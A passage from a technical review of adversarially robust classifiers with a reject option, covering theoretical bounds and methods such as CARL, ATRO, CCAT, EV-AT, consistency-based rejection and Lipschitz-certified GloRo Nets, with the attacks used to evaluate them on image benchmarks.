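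Richer classes have weaker guarantees. For classifiers that split a plane with a straight line, Edelman and Goel prove a bound of order $T^{2/3}$ on the two kinds of failure combined, which is 464 failures over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They leave three or more dimensions open. In concurrent work, Yu and Blanchard prove a bound of order $T^{3/4}$ for linear classifiers in any number of dimensions. They also prove a similar bound for every class with a finite VC dimension, but only against attackers who fix their injections in advance.

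These last bounds are too loose to be useful for streams of realistic length. For VC dimension 2 and 10,000 rounds, the limit on wrongful abstentions is about 160,000, which exceeds the number of rounds, T. If the unstated constant is 1, the limit falls below T only after about a trillion rounds. The result shows that learning is possible in principle, and better algorithms may exist, since these upper bounds are far above the lower bounds.

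### The price on clean inputs

Al Makdah and colleagues study a classifier that has a fixed decision boundary and abstains on a region of inputs, where the inputs come from two classes with known distributions. They define the nominal error as the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects, and the adversarial error as the share of attacked inputs that it accepts and mislabels. They prove that enlarging the abstain region always raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, whatever the region's shape and whatever the attacker can do.

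For example, suppose a larger region takes in six more clean inputs, five of which the classifier had labelled correctly, and eight attacked inputs that it had mislabelled. The nominal error rises by five, because the sixth clean input already counted as an error, and the adversarial error falls by eight.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, which count a rejection as an error on clean inputs and as a success on attacked ones. It also requires the added region to contain clean inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. If there are none, abstaining there does not increase the error on clean inputs. The nearest-neighbour classifier of Balcan and colleagues uses this by abstaining mostly in empty parts of feature space.

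The theorem compares a region only with a larger one that contains it, but two regions with the same nominal error can have very different adversarial errors. For inputs on a line, Al Makdah and colleagues show that the best region must meet a condition: moving an edge outwards reduces adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error, whichever edge is moved. Otherwise the operator could lower adversarial error at the same nominal error by widening the region at one edge and narrowing it at another. They also note that a classifier without a reject option could sometimes match both error rates with a different decision boundary, so the theorem does not show that abstaining is the better way to improve robustness.

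### Why the half-budget theorem still holds

Tramèr's theorem turns a detector into a classifier that is robust at half the perturbation budget. This is consistent with the result of Balcan and colleagues, whose attacker beats every classifier that must answer, because the theorem's construction has to search the changes that the attacker could have made. If the classifier knew the attacker's random line, it could search along it for an input that the detector accepts and return that input's label. Since it does not know the line, it would have to search in every direction, and would find training examples of every class.

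Halving the attacker's budget makes no difference when the attacker may submit any input. If a fixed detector accepts even one misclassified input, it then fails on every input under Tramèr's measure, because the attacker can always submit the misclassified one. Rejectron avoids this by choosing its rejections after seeing the test set, and the learners in the stream avoid it by changing after every round. Errors are also defined differently, because an altered input in Tramèr's setting keeps the label of the original, whereas a replaced or injected input has its own correct label.

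The trade-off that Al Makdah and colleagues describe fits the theorem directly, since both count rejections the same way. Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier also trades performance on clean inputs for robustness.

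## Training a network to abstain on attacked inputs

Ordinary adversarial training does not give the classifier the option to abstain, so training a selective classifier to withstand attack requires two changes. The loss must treat abstaining on an attacked input as acceptable, and the attack that generates the training examples must search for inputs that the classifier mislabels instead of abstaining.

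Some methods learn the acceptance rule by training an extra output or a second function together with the classifier. Others keep a simple threshold on the network's outputs and train the network to have low confidence on attacked inputs.

### An extra class for abstaining

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, gave the network one more output than there are classes. If this extra output has the highest score, the classifier abstains. Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), aims to minimize

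$$\mathcal R(f)=\mathcal R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f)+\lambda\,\mathcal R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)$$

The natural error $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects. The adversarial error $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation yields an accepted error, and λ sets its weight in the sum of the two. Robust error with detection counts an input once even if it fails in both ways, but the sum counts both failures. The sum therefore rises by λ for each clean abstention that an attacker can turn into an accepted error.

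Error rates have no useful gradient, so training needs smooth substitutes, called surrogate losses. For clean images, CARL uses the ordinary loss −log $p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. For attacked images, it uses one of two losses that also involve $p_a$, the probability of the abstain class:

$$\ell^{(1)}=-\log(p_y+p_a)\qquad\qquad \ell^{(2)}=(-\log p_y)(-\log p_a)$$

Suppose a network assigns an attacked stop sign probabilities of 0.10 for "stop", 0.80 for "abstain" and 0.10 for "yield". The ordinary loss is 2.30, as if the network had made a serious mistake, but the two CARL losses are 0.11 and 0.51. If the network instead assigns 0.10 to "abstain" and 0.80 to "yield", the ordinary loss is still 2.30, while the CARL losses rise to 1.61 and 5.30.

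The attack step was harder to get right. When Laidlaw and Feizi let PGD maximize these losses directly, training often failed to converge, because the attack ran out of useful gradients. They had more success with an objective based on the logits z:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{abstain}}=\max_{i\ne y,a} z_i-\max(z_y,z_a)$$

The objective is positive exactly when a wrong class beats both the true class and the abstain class. A second version starts by attacking only the true label and gradually shifts to this objective, which helps PGD avoid getting stuck. Networks trained against one version tended to be weak against the other, so Laidlaw and Feizi chose between them at random during training. They also shrank PGD's steps over the course of a run, because the accepted errors lie in gaps between the region where the network gives the right label and the region where it abstains, and a full-sized step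 could jump over a narrow gap.

They compared CARL with a simple baseline, an adversarially trained network that abstains whenever an attack can change its label within a distance γ. Let F(r) be the share of clean inputs that this network mislabels or that lie within r of its decision boundary. The baseline's natural error is F(γ), and its adversarial error is at most F(ε − γ). At γ = ε/2 the two expressions are equal, and the abstention rule becomes Tramèr's method for building a detector from a classifier.

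These are the results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

| Classifier | Clean: right | Clean: rejected | Clean: wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Baseline, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Baseline, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, first loss, λ = 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| CARL, first loss, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
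| CARL, second loss, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, second loss, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that CARL outperforms the baseline. The margin is small on CIFAR-10. With the second loss and λ = 1/2, CARL's rate of correct answers at γ = 4/255 is 1.5 points higher than the baseline's, and its adversarial error is one point lower. On MNIST, CARL has less than half the baseline's adversarial error at the same natural error.

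The comparison probably makes the baseline look better than it is, because Laidlaw and Feizi attacked it with PGD alone, whereas for CARL they ran six attacks and counted an input as lost if any of them succeeded. With the first loss and λ = 1, the best single attack caused accepted errors on 30.1% of images, and the six together did so on 35.8%. Each of these related attacks missed errors that others found, so a seventh would probably find more, and CARL's true adversarial error may also be higher than the table shows.

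CARL's clearest advantage is on clean images. With the first loss and λ = 1, it answers 69.9% of them, the same share as the baseline at γ = 4/255, but it is wrong on only 2.6% of the images it answers, compared with 10.0% for the baseline. Training the network to abstain on attacked images apparently also made it abstain on many clean images it would otherwise have misclassified. The same network abstained on every image of pure noise, although it was not trained on any. CARL also needs far less computation to run, because the baseline has to attack every input before deciding whether to answer.

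Both methods had to reject about a third of clean images to bring adversarial error below 30%. CARL's loss also does not penalize rejections that an attacker forces, and Laidlaw and Feizi did not measure how easily an attacker can force them.

### A cost for every rejection

Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, do put a price on them. Their method trains two functions for a two-class problem, a classifier h whose sign gives the label and a rejector r that accepts an input when it is positive. With labels y = ±1, the loss on an input is

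$$L(h,r;x,y)=\mathbf 1\{y\,h(x)\le 0,\ r(x)>0\}+c\,\mathbf 1\{r(x)\le 0\}$$

An accepted error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. The value of c must be below 1/2 because guessing between two classes has an expected loss of 1/2, so a rejection with a higher loss would never be worthwhile. Training minimizes the average of the highest loss the attacker can cause within the ε-ball. In practice, it replaces the true loss with a hinge loss, a piecewise linear upper bound that has usable gradients.

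ATRO's attack step therefore looks for an accepted error or, failing that, a rejection. Suppose an attacker can make a classifier reject a stop sign but can't make it accept a wrong label. CARL's adversarial error ignores that input, whereas ATRO assigns it a loss of c. Training with ATRO thus encourages the classifier to keep answering slightly altered inputs if it can. If an attack turns an abstention into an accepted error, ATRO's loss rises from c to 1, a change that robust error with detection does not count. But ATRO assigns a rejection the same loss whether the attacker changed the input a little or a lot.

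A surrogate loss is calibrated if minimizing it also minimizes the true loss. Laidlaw and Feizi required only that their losses approach zero when the network is confident in either the right label or abstaining, and grow without limit when it is confident in neither. These conditions do not guarantee calibration.

In *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024) characterized which surrogate losses are calibrated for linear classifiers that can abstain and whose inputs an attacker can alter. Convex surrogates, which are the easiest to minimize, are not calibrated in this setting, and a condition that guarantees calibration under attack when the classifier cannot abstain is no longer enough when it can. The researchers proposed two non-convex losses, smoothed or ramped versions of a two-step staircase, and argued from numerical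 evidence that these meet the requirements for calibration.

The steps of the staircase correspond to a right answer, a rejection and an error. A convex loss cannot level off at the middle step, so training can keep lowering the loss by changing the score without changing the output. The analysis covers only linear classifiers, and training a deep network is a non-convex problem whatever the loss. But the analysis shows that the choice of surrogate is a possible source of failure, separate from a weak attack step.

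### An estimate of the true label's probability

Confidence is a poor acceptance score under attack because an attacker can raise it for a wrong label. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, start from the probability that the network gives to the true class, a score that would not have this weakness.

If a network gives its top class a probability above one half, every other class has a probability below one half. The true class then has a probability above one half exactly when the network's prediction is correct. A classifier that accepted an input only when the top class and the true class both had probabilities above one half would therefore never accept an error.

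Nobody knows the true class when the classifier is in use, so the network has to estimate the probability it gave that class. Pang and colleagues add an output A(x) between 0 and 1 and train it so that A(x) times the confidence matches the true class's probability. They call this product the rectified confidence, and their method rectified rejection. If an attacked stop sign gets 0.84 for "yield" and 0.11 for "stop", A should be 0.11/0.84, or about 0.13. To get the error accepted at a threshold of 0.5, the attacker also has to push A above 0.60.

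The training loss adds this matching term to an ordinary adversarial training loss. The attack used in training comes from the chosen adversarial training method, so it targets the label and not A. The network therefore learns good values of A for inputs that fool the classifier, but not specifically for inputs optimized against both the classifier and A. Pang and colleagues did test their module against attacks that took the acceptance rule into account, and reported improvements with several forms of adversarial training.

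The guarantee holds only as far as A is accurate, and judging whether A should be high amounts to judging whether the label is right. The method therefore replaces one hard problem with another that has only two answers, which may be an advantage.

### Low confidence as a training target

In confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), Stutz and colleagues changed what the network is trained to predict on attacked inputs, so that a simple confidence threshold would reject them without an extra output.

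They suspected that standard adversarial training fails against unfamiliar attacks because it trains a network to be highly confident in the right label everywhere in the ε-ball. The network cannot sensibly keep that confidence beyond the ball, since it will eventually reach images of other classes. A network that has learned to become less certain towards the edge of the ball can stay uncertain beyond it.

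For an input with true label y, a perturbation δ and K classes, the CCAT target is

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac1K,\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here onehot(y) gives probability 1 to the true class and 0 to the others. The target mixes onehot(y) with a uniform distribution over all classes. The weight on onehot(y) falls as the perturbation grows, and the exponent ρ sets how fast it falls.

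With ten classes, ρ = 10 and a perturbation of a tenth of the budget, the weight is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. The true class also gets its tenth of the remaining 0.65, so its target probability is 0.35 + 0.065 = 0.41. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Size of change, as a share of ε | Weight on the true label | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
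| 1% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In each batch, half of the images are clean and half are attacked. The attack step maximizes the network's confidence in a wrong class, which is the right objective against a classifier that abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. The loss then compares the network's output on each attacked image with that image's softened target.

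The target's fast decline explains the forced rejections that Chen and colleagues found on MNIST. At a threshold of 0.80, the target falls into the rejection region once the change exceeds 2.5% of the budget. The MNIST network was trained with ε = 0.3, so this is a change of less than 0.008, or about two brightness steps. Chen and colleagues' error curve rises steeply at changes of about this size, so the network was roughly matching its training target.

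#### Where the softened target helps

Stutz and colleagues give a two-point example in which the softened target improves accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose 60% of the data sits at 0 with label B and 40% at ε with label A, and an attack of size ε moves each point onto the other. In standard adversarial training on half clean and half attacked inputs, 60% of the labels at each point are then B. The network therefore learns to predict B everywhere and is wrong on 40% of clean inputs.

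Under CCAT, the target for an input that the attack has moved by the full budget is 0.5 for each label. The average target for B at 0 is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the average target for A at ε is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The network now labels both points correctly, but a selective classifier with a threshold above 0.80 would reject both.

Stutz and colleagues mainly claim that their method, CCAT, generalizes to attacks not used in training. They trained it only on ℓ∞ perturbations and tested it on larger ones and on perturbations measured by other distances. They also tested attacks confined to the border of an image, attacks that start from inputs showing no object, and ordinary corruptions such as blur. They report that CCAT was more robust to these attacks than standard adversarial training, and more accurate on clean images. CCAT also did better in their SVHN test against a familiar type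 of attack.

They tested each attack with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, which was unusually thorough for the time. They also gave the adversarially trained networks a reject option, which improved those networks' results as well.

#### The result under stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues later attacked CCAT with methods designed for selective classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with no penalty for rejecting perturbed inputs, CCAT had a total robust loss of 0.723, compared with 0.500 for an adversarially trained network that used a confidence threshold but had not been trained to abstain. CCAT did much worse even though this setting is the most favourable for methods that work by rejecting inputs.

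On MNIST, under the same rule, CCAT had performed far better than its rivals. That test allowed larger changes than those used in training, which is the situation CCAT is meant for. Handwritten digits are also simpler images, with more empty space between the classes. The two results suggest that extrapolating low confidence can work, but is not reliable for photographs.

The attack step in training is a likely reason for the CIFAR-10 result. CCAT lowers the network's confidence only at the inputs that this attack finds. The nearly flat outputs that make CCAT slow to attack in testing also give the training attack little gradient to follow, so it may miss small regions where the network is highly confident in a wrong class. A better search can then find those regions.

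### Evidential adversarial training

The July 2026 benchmark by Sournac and colleagues includes their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT). EV-AT is meant to keep uncertainty stable under attack, so that the network still accepts its correct answers and remains uncertain about its errors.

An EV-AT network outputs an amount of evidence, zero or more, for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is $\alpha_k/S$, where S is the sum of the parameters. For three classes, evidence of (17, 0, 0) gives parameters (18, 1, 1) and probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With no evidence, each class has a probability of one third. Parameters ten times as large would give the same probabilities but a narrower distribution around them.

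The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{EV}}(\alpha,y)+\beta\,D(\eta,\eta^{\mathrm{adv}}),\qquad \eta=\log\alpha$$

The first term applies to clean images. It rewards evidence for the true class and penalizes evidence for the others. The second term compares the logarithms of the parameters on the clean image and on its attacked version, using a measure of difference D taken from IKL-AT, and β sets its weight. (The paper defines the main part of the clean loss as the negative logarithm of the true class's predicted probability. Its supplement names a slightly different loss, which averages that logarithm over the Dirichlet distribution and so also penalizes low total evidence.)

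The attack step searches for the perturbation that maximizes D, which is the one that changes the evidence most, whether or not the predicted label changes. It doesn't use the true label. An attack that only raises or lowers confidence, like Galil and El-Yaniv's, would also increase D, so the training at least covers attacks of that kind.

Sournac and colleagues prove that if no component of η moves by more than ρ, every class probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$. With ρ = 0.05, a label's probability of 0.90 can fall no lower than 0.81. They prove similar bounds for the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which their acceptance rule uses as its score. These bounds are not certificates, because nothing guarantees that the components of η stay within ρ of their original values. Training only makes large movements rarer at the inputs that the attack finds.

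#### Accuracy and ranking in the benchmark

The benchmark compares EV-AT with six other forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It uses two network architectures and four kinds of data augmentation, and trains each combination three times. A fair comparison between methods needs the same architecture and augmentation, because augmentation alone can change how well a network ranks its errors.

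Networks with higher robust accuracy were not reliably better at assigning more uncertainty to their errors than to their right answers. With the augmentation Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, IKL-AT classified 55.9% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, 3.8 points more than standard adversarial training. But the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was less uncertain than a randomly chosen error was only 90.3%, against 97.1% for standard adversarial training. These two effects offset each other, so accepted errors as a share of all inputs, averaged over all coverages, were nearly equal, at 12.1% for IKL-AT and 12.2% for standard adversarial training.

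This helps explain why three strong methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked images at a selective risk of 5%. The additional images a method classifies correctly are of little use to an operator if their uncertainty is as high as the errors', because a threshold strict enough to remove the errors also removes those correct answers.

#### The gains and where they come from

On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, EV-AT had higher accuracy and lower accepted error than TRADES-AWP, which had the best trade-off between the two among the other methods. Averaged over clean and attacked images and over the four augmentations, EV-AT's accuracy was 71.8%, against 70.3% for TRADES-AWP. Its average accepted error was 6.5%, against 7.7%. Each training epoch took about a third less time than with TRADES-AWP, and the network needs only one forward pass to decide whether to answer.

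Much of EV-AT's improvement in accuracy is on clean images. With basic augmentation, EV-AT classified 88.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.0% for IKL-AT, but under AutoAttack IKL-AT was slightly more accurate, at 56.2% compared with 55.4%. EV-AT still had the lower accepted-error average under attack in that test, at 10.7% compared with 11.3%.

EV-AT also did not outperform the other methods in every test. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, IKL-AT beat it on both measures. With the smaller network on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training had a slightly lower accepted-error average than EV-AT in two of the four augmentation settings. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, EV-AT beat IKL-AT in both settings that Sournac and colleagues tried, though both networks classified fewer than one in five attacked images correctly.

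The supplement includes a fairer test, in which every method uses the same acceptance score, the entropy of its predicted probabilities. With Cutout and 100 steps of PGD, the accepted-error average on attacked images was 13.1% for EV-AT and 13.4% for TRADES-AWP. EV-AT's advantage was larger on clean images, at 2.9% against 3.6%. The main results give EV-AT 2.6% on clean images, so they appear to use a different score, although the paper states entropy as its rule.

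Sournac and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, one at a time. The figures are averages over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images:

| Version of EV-AT | Accuracy | Accepted-error average |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.5% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary classification loss on clean images | 69.6% | 7.9% |
| No perturbation of the weights | 68.5% | 8.2% |
| Attack step that seeks a wrong label | 71.3% | 6.4% |
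| No comparison of clean and attacked evidence | 20.1% | 37.7% |

The third row concerns adversarial weight perturbation, an existing technique that also nudges the network's weights in a harmful direction during training. Without it, EV-AT ranked errors slightly worse than standard adversarial training, whose accepted-error average was 7.9% in the same setting. TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT also use the technique, so comparing EV-AT with them is fair, but EV-AT's advantage over standard adversarial training depends on it.

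More surprisingly, replacing the attack on the evidence with an ordinary attack on the label (fourth row) gave a slightly better ranking of errors and almost the same accuracy. The gains therefore don't seem to come from the evidence-based attack step. They depend more on the loss for clean images and on the term that keeps the evidence stable.

#### What the test attacks were looking for

The supplement's protocol lists three test attacks: AutoAttack, PGD with 20 steps, and PGD with 100 steps. All three search for inputs that the classifier mislabels, without also trying to make it accept them, so any errors that pass the threshold are a by-product.

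The difference between AutoAttack and PGD shows how much this can matter. These are the results on attacked CIFAR-10 images for networks trained with Cutout:

| Method | Attack | Accuracy | Right answer less uncertain than error | Accepted-error average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | AutoAttack | 52.1% | 97.1% | 12.2% |
| Standard adversarial training | PGD, 20 steps | 55.5% | 77.7% | 15.4% |
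| IKL-AT | AutoAttack | 55.9% | 90.3% | 12.1% |
| IKL-AT | PGD, 20 steps | 59.9% | 75.2% | 14.0% |
| EV-AT | AutoAttack | 56.5% | 96.1% | 10.4% |
| EV-AT | PGD, 20 steps | 60.7% | 79.2% | 12.7% |

AutoAttack often stops just past the decision boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss. PGD caused fewer errors in every network, but the networks made those errors with much higher confidence.

For EV-AT, the accepted-error average under AutoAttack is close to the best that its accuracy allows. If every error were more uncertain than every right answer, an error rate e would give an average of e²/2, which is 9.5% under AutoAttack. Under PGD, the best possible average is lower, at 7.7%, because there are fewer errors, but the actual average is 12.7%. Uncertainty therefore separated errors from right answers almost perfectly under AutoAttack but rather poorly under PGD, although neither attack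 targets the uncertainty ranking.

EV-AT kept its lead over both methods under PGD, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. But an attack that maximized confidence in a wrong class, or directly lowered the entropy of wrong predictions, could change the methods' ranking as well as their scores, as the re-evaluation of CCAT did on CIFAR-10.

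## Checking whether the label could change nearby

A confidence score describes a network's output at one input, and an attacker can raise it there. A classifier can instead check the surrounding inputs, answering only if they all get the same label as the input it received and abstaining otherwise. If an attack has pushed an image just past a decision boundary, some nearby inputs still get the original label, so the classifier abstains.

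An input to a deep network has too many nearby inputs to check them all. The classifier can search for one with a different label, but the search may miss it. It can instead try to prove that none exists, but the bounds used in such proofs are conservative and lead to unnecessary abstentions.

### A gradient search before every answer

Chen and colleagues built the search version, consistent-prediction rejection (CPR). It can be added to any network that has no reject option. For each input x, it works as follows:

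1. Take the network's label for x.
2. Run m steps of PGD from x, within a small distance r called the consistency radius, raising the loss for that label. Call the end point T(x).
3. If the network gives T(x) the same label, return it. Otherwise abstain.

The search tries to change the label the network assigned, so it does not require the true label. It has no random start, and the same input always produces the same output.

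Laidlaw and Feizi had used this kind of rule as their baseline, and Tramèr had used an exact version to build a detector from a classifier. Chen and colleagues describe their work as the first to implement and evaluate the rule systematically, using attacks designed to break it.

The consistency radius determines how often the classifier abstains. Chen and colleagues set it so that the classifier rejected about 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 and SVHN images that the network labelled correctly, and about 1% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, this gave a radius of 0.0055, or 1.4 brightness steps, while the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps. Clean images that the network mislabels tend to lie close to the boundary, so the rule can reject a larger share of them.

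### What a margin around the boundary can achieve

An exact version of the check rejects every input within r = δε of the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues proved that, if rejecting an input changed by up to αε counts as an error, the resulting classifier's error is at most the underlying network's robust error at the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε.

The proof considers the two ways in which the classifier can fail on a clean input x:

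- It rejects some x′ within αε of x. Then x′ is within δε of the boundary, so the network gives a wrong label somewhere within (α + δ)ε of x.
- It accepts some x″ within ε of x and mislabels it. Then everything within δε of x″ has that wrong label. Moving from x″ towards x by δε leads to a mislabelled point only (1 − δ)ε from x.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which the network labels every clean input correctly and each one lies at least 3ε/4 from the boundary. The classifier rejects everything within ε/4 of the boundary. If the attack budget ε is 8 brightness steps, clean images are at least 6 steps from the boundary, and the classifier rejects everything within 2 steps of it on either side.

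A change of up to 4 steps leaves an image at least 2 steps from the boundary, so the classifier still returns the right label. A change of 8 steps can move the image across the boundary, but at most 2 steps past it, where the classifier abstains. The attacker can never make the classifier return a wrong label, and can force it to abstain only with a change of more than 4 steps. Without the reject option, the same network would fail on every image less than 8 steps from the boundary.

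The margin on real images was narrower, at 1.4 steps. With that margin, even an exact check guarantees protection only for CIFAR-10 images at least 6.6 steps from the boundary. A margin of 4 steps would protect images as close as 4 steps to the boundary, but it would also reject far more clean images, as Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline did.

### Attacks on the search

To get an error accepted, an attacker has to find an image x″ for which the network gives the same wrong label to x″ and to the end point of the search, T(x″). Chen and colleagues' strongest attack maximizes

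$$\log p_j(x'')+\log p_j(T(x''))$$

for each wrong class j in turn and keeps the best result. The search has no usable gradient of its own, so the attack uses BPDA, a technique that replaces the missing gradient with that of a simple stand-in. A simpler attack maximizes only the first term and ignores the search.

To force a rejection, an attacker needs an image x′ whose label differs from that of T(x′). One attack minimizes the network's confidence at x′, because the search can easily change a low-confidence label. Another lowers the confidence at both x′ and T(x′). A third raises the probability of a chosen class at x′ while lowering it at T(x′).

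The table gives the robust accuracy with detection of an adversarially trained network with CPR, at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two:

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 97.6% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| High confidence in a wrong class at x″ | 97.8% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| High confidence in a wrong class at x″ and T(x″) | 96.1% | 56.7% | 57.4% |
| All attacks together | 96.1% | 55.8% | 56.7% |

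Testing with AutoAttack alone would have overstated the accuracy on SVHN by more than eight percentage points. On photographs, the attack that ignores the search worked almost as well as the one that accounts for it. An attacker who pushes an image far enough into a wrong class apparently gets past the search without modeling it, so keeping the search secret would give an operator very little protection.

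Attackers can also make CPR reject many inputs, but they need fairly large changes. One MNIST test used a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean inputs against stability under attack. When the attacker could change pixels by up to 0.3, CPR on this network kept the right label on only 0.4% of digits. When rejecting an altered digit counted as a failure only if its pixels had changed by at most 0.03, the total robust loss was 0.042, the same as when rejecting altered digits never counted as a failure. By contrast, attackers needed only a tiny change to make CCAT reject a digit.

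### Results against confidence thresholds

Chen and colleagues compared CPR with five other selective classifiers, including CCAT, rectified rejection and two networks with a confidence threshold. These are the total robust losses when rejecting a perturbed input costs nothing, which makes them equal to the robust error with detection:

| Images | Budget | Best other method | CPR, adversarial training | CPR, TRADES |
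|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.245 | 0.096 | 0.133 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.471 | 0.442 | 0.380 |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 0.874 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.429 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.781 |

The larger budget on each dataset allows larger changes than those used in training. CPR had the lowest loss in every row. The CIFAR-10 figures at 8/255 hardly change if rejecting images altered by up to a tenth of the budget counts as a failure, with CPR's losses at 0.433 and 0.429, against 0.500 for the best alternative. Another method had a lower loss than CPR only on MNIST, under the ramp loss with t = 2.

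The comparison on CIFAR-10 isolates the effect of the acceptance rule fairly well. An adversarially trained network had a loss of 0.500 with a confidence threshold and 0.433 with CPR. Both rules rejected about 5% of the clean images that the network labelled correctly. The robustness tests used 1,000 images, so each loss has a standard error of about 0.016. The difference of 0.067 is unlikely to be due to chance, though some of the smaller differences on SVHN could be.

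These results also pass Tramèr's check. CPR's 57% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 implies that a classifier with 57% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, and the best one in Tramèr's survey had 79% at that radius. On MNIST, 90% at 0.4 implies 90% at 0.2, and the survey lists a classifier with 94% at 0.25.

An attacker could still make the best version of CPR fail on 43% of CIFAR-10 images at the ordinary budget and on 78% at double the budget. CPR is also slow. With ten PGD steps, each answer takes twelve forward and ten backward passes through the network, whereas a confidence threshold needs one forward pass. Chen and colleagues list this extra computation as a limitation.

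### When the search finds nothing

Finding a nearby input with a different label proves that the label can change, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it can't, because the PGD search tries only ten or twenty points along a single path. An attacker therefore needs only an image from which this path fails to reach the right label, not a region in which every label is wrong.

More steps make such a failure rarer but do not rule it out. Chen and colleagues found little improvement beyond ten steps. Even a perfect search would not stop an attacker who can push an image further past the boundary than the consistency radius.

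To close both gaps, the classifier needs a proof that covers the attacker's full budget. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, point out that an input cannot be an adversarial example if the prediction provably cannot change within the allowed distance. If someone altered the input, the original was within that distance and so had the same label.

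Exact proofs are too slow for large networks. Wong and Kolter instead enclose all the outputs that an allowed change could produce in a larger convex region, which is easier to analyse. If every output in that region gives the same label, no allowed change can alter the label. Otherwise the proof fails, although the classifier may still be robust. This method therefore errs by rejecting too much, unlike a search, which accepts too much.

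### Abstaining on the basis of a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which a function's output can change with its input. If the constant for a logit is 5, moving the input by 0.2 changes that logit by at most 1. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses such bounds to add an abstain output to an ordinary network, and calls the result a GloRo Net.

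Let j be the class with the highest logit $z_j$, and let $K_i$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of logit i. The added output is

$$z_\bot=\max_{i\ne j}\big\{z_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\big\}$$

The value $z_\bot$ is the highest a rival class could have if its logit rose as fast as possible while the top class's logit, $z_j$, fell as fast as possible. The classifier abstains if $z_\bot$ is at least as high as $z_j$.

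Suppose a sign reader has logits of 4 for "stop", 1 for "yield" and 0 for "limit 50", and every K is 5. At ε = 0.2, the abstain output is 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3, so the sign reader answers "stop". At ε = 0.4, the abstain output is 5, so it abstains. It answers up to a distance of (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds the difference between two logits directly, because the two logits may not reach their separate worst cases at the same input.

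#### What the guarantee covers

Leino and colleagues prove that whenever a GloRo Net answers, the underlying network gives the same label to every input within ε of the one received. If an attacker altered the image by at most ε, the original is among those inputs, so the answer is the label the underlying network would have given the original.

An attacker can therefore cause an accepted error only if the underlying network already mislabels the clean image. In that case, the guarantee does not stop the attacker from turning an abstention into an accepted error. For example, if the network takes a clean stop sign for a yield sign and the classifier abstains because the image is near the boundary, an attacker can push the image deeper into "yield". The classifier then accepts it, with a valid proof that the wrong label is stable.

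Leino and colleagues also define global robustness, which requires that no two inputs within ε of each other get different labels, though the classifier may abstain on either. A GloRo Net built with ε/2 satisfies this, by the same halfway-point argument as Tramèr's detector. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly, an attacker who can change the image by up to ε, twice the distance used in the check, cannot make the classifier accept a wrong label. As before, clean images that the classifier rejects are not protected.

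#### Computing the bound

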